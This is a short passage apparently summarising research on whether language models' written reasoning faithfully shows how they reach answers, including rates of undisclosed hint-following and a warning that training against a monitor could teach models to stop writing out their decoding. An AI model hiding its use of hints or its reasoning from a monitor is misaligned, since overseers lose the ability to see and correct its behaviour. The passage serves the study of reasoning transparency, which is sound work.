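The models often wrote out the decoding even when they did not need to. Undisclosed hint-following stayed at or below 30% for every model on every type of decoding task, including the easy ones. The researchers suspect that training encourages models to write out the decoding, and warn that further training against a monitor could remove this habit.

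When a model needs written steps to solve a problem, those steps reveal more about how it reached its answer, but mistakes in them are also more likely to affect that answer, as Jia and Mu showed by planting errors. Internal commitment should therefore be most common on easy problems, and written commitment should do the most harm on hard ones. Even on hard problems, a model can recover from a written mistake, as Iwase and colleagues found by regenerating the ends of failed attempts.
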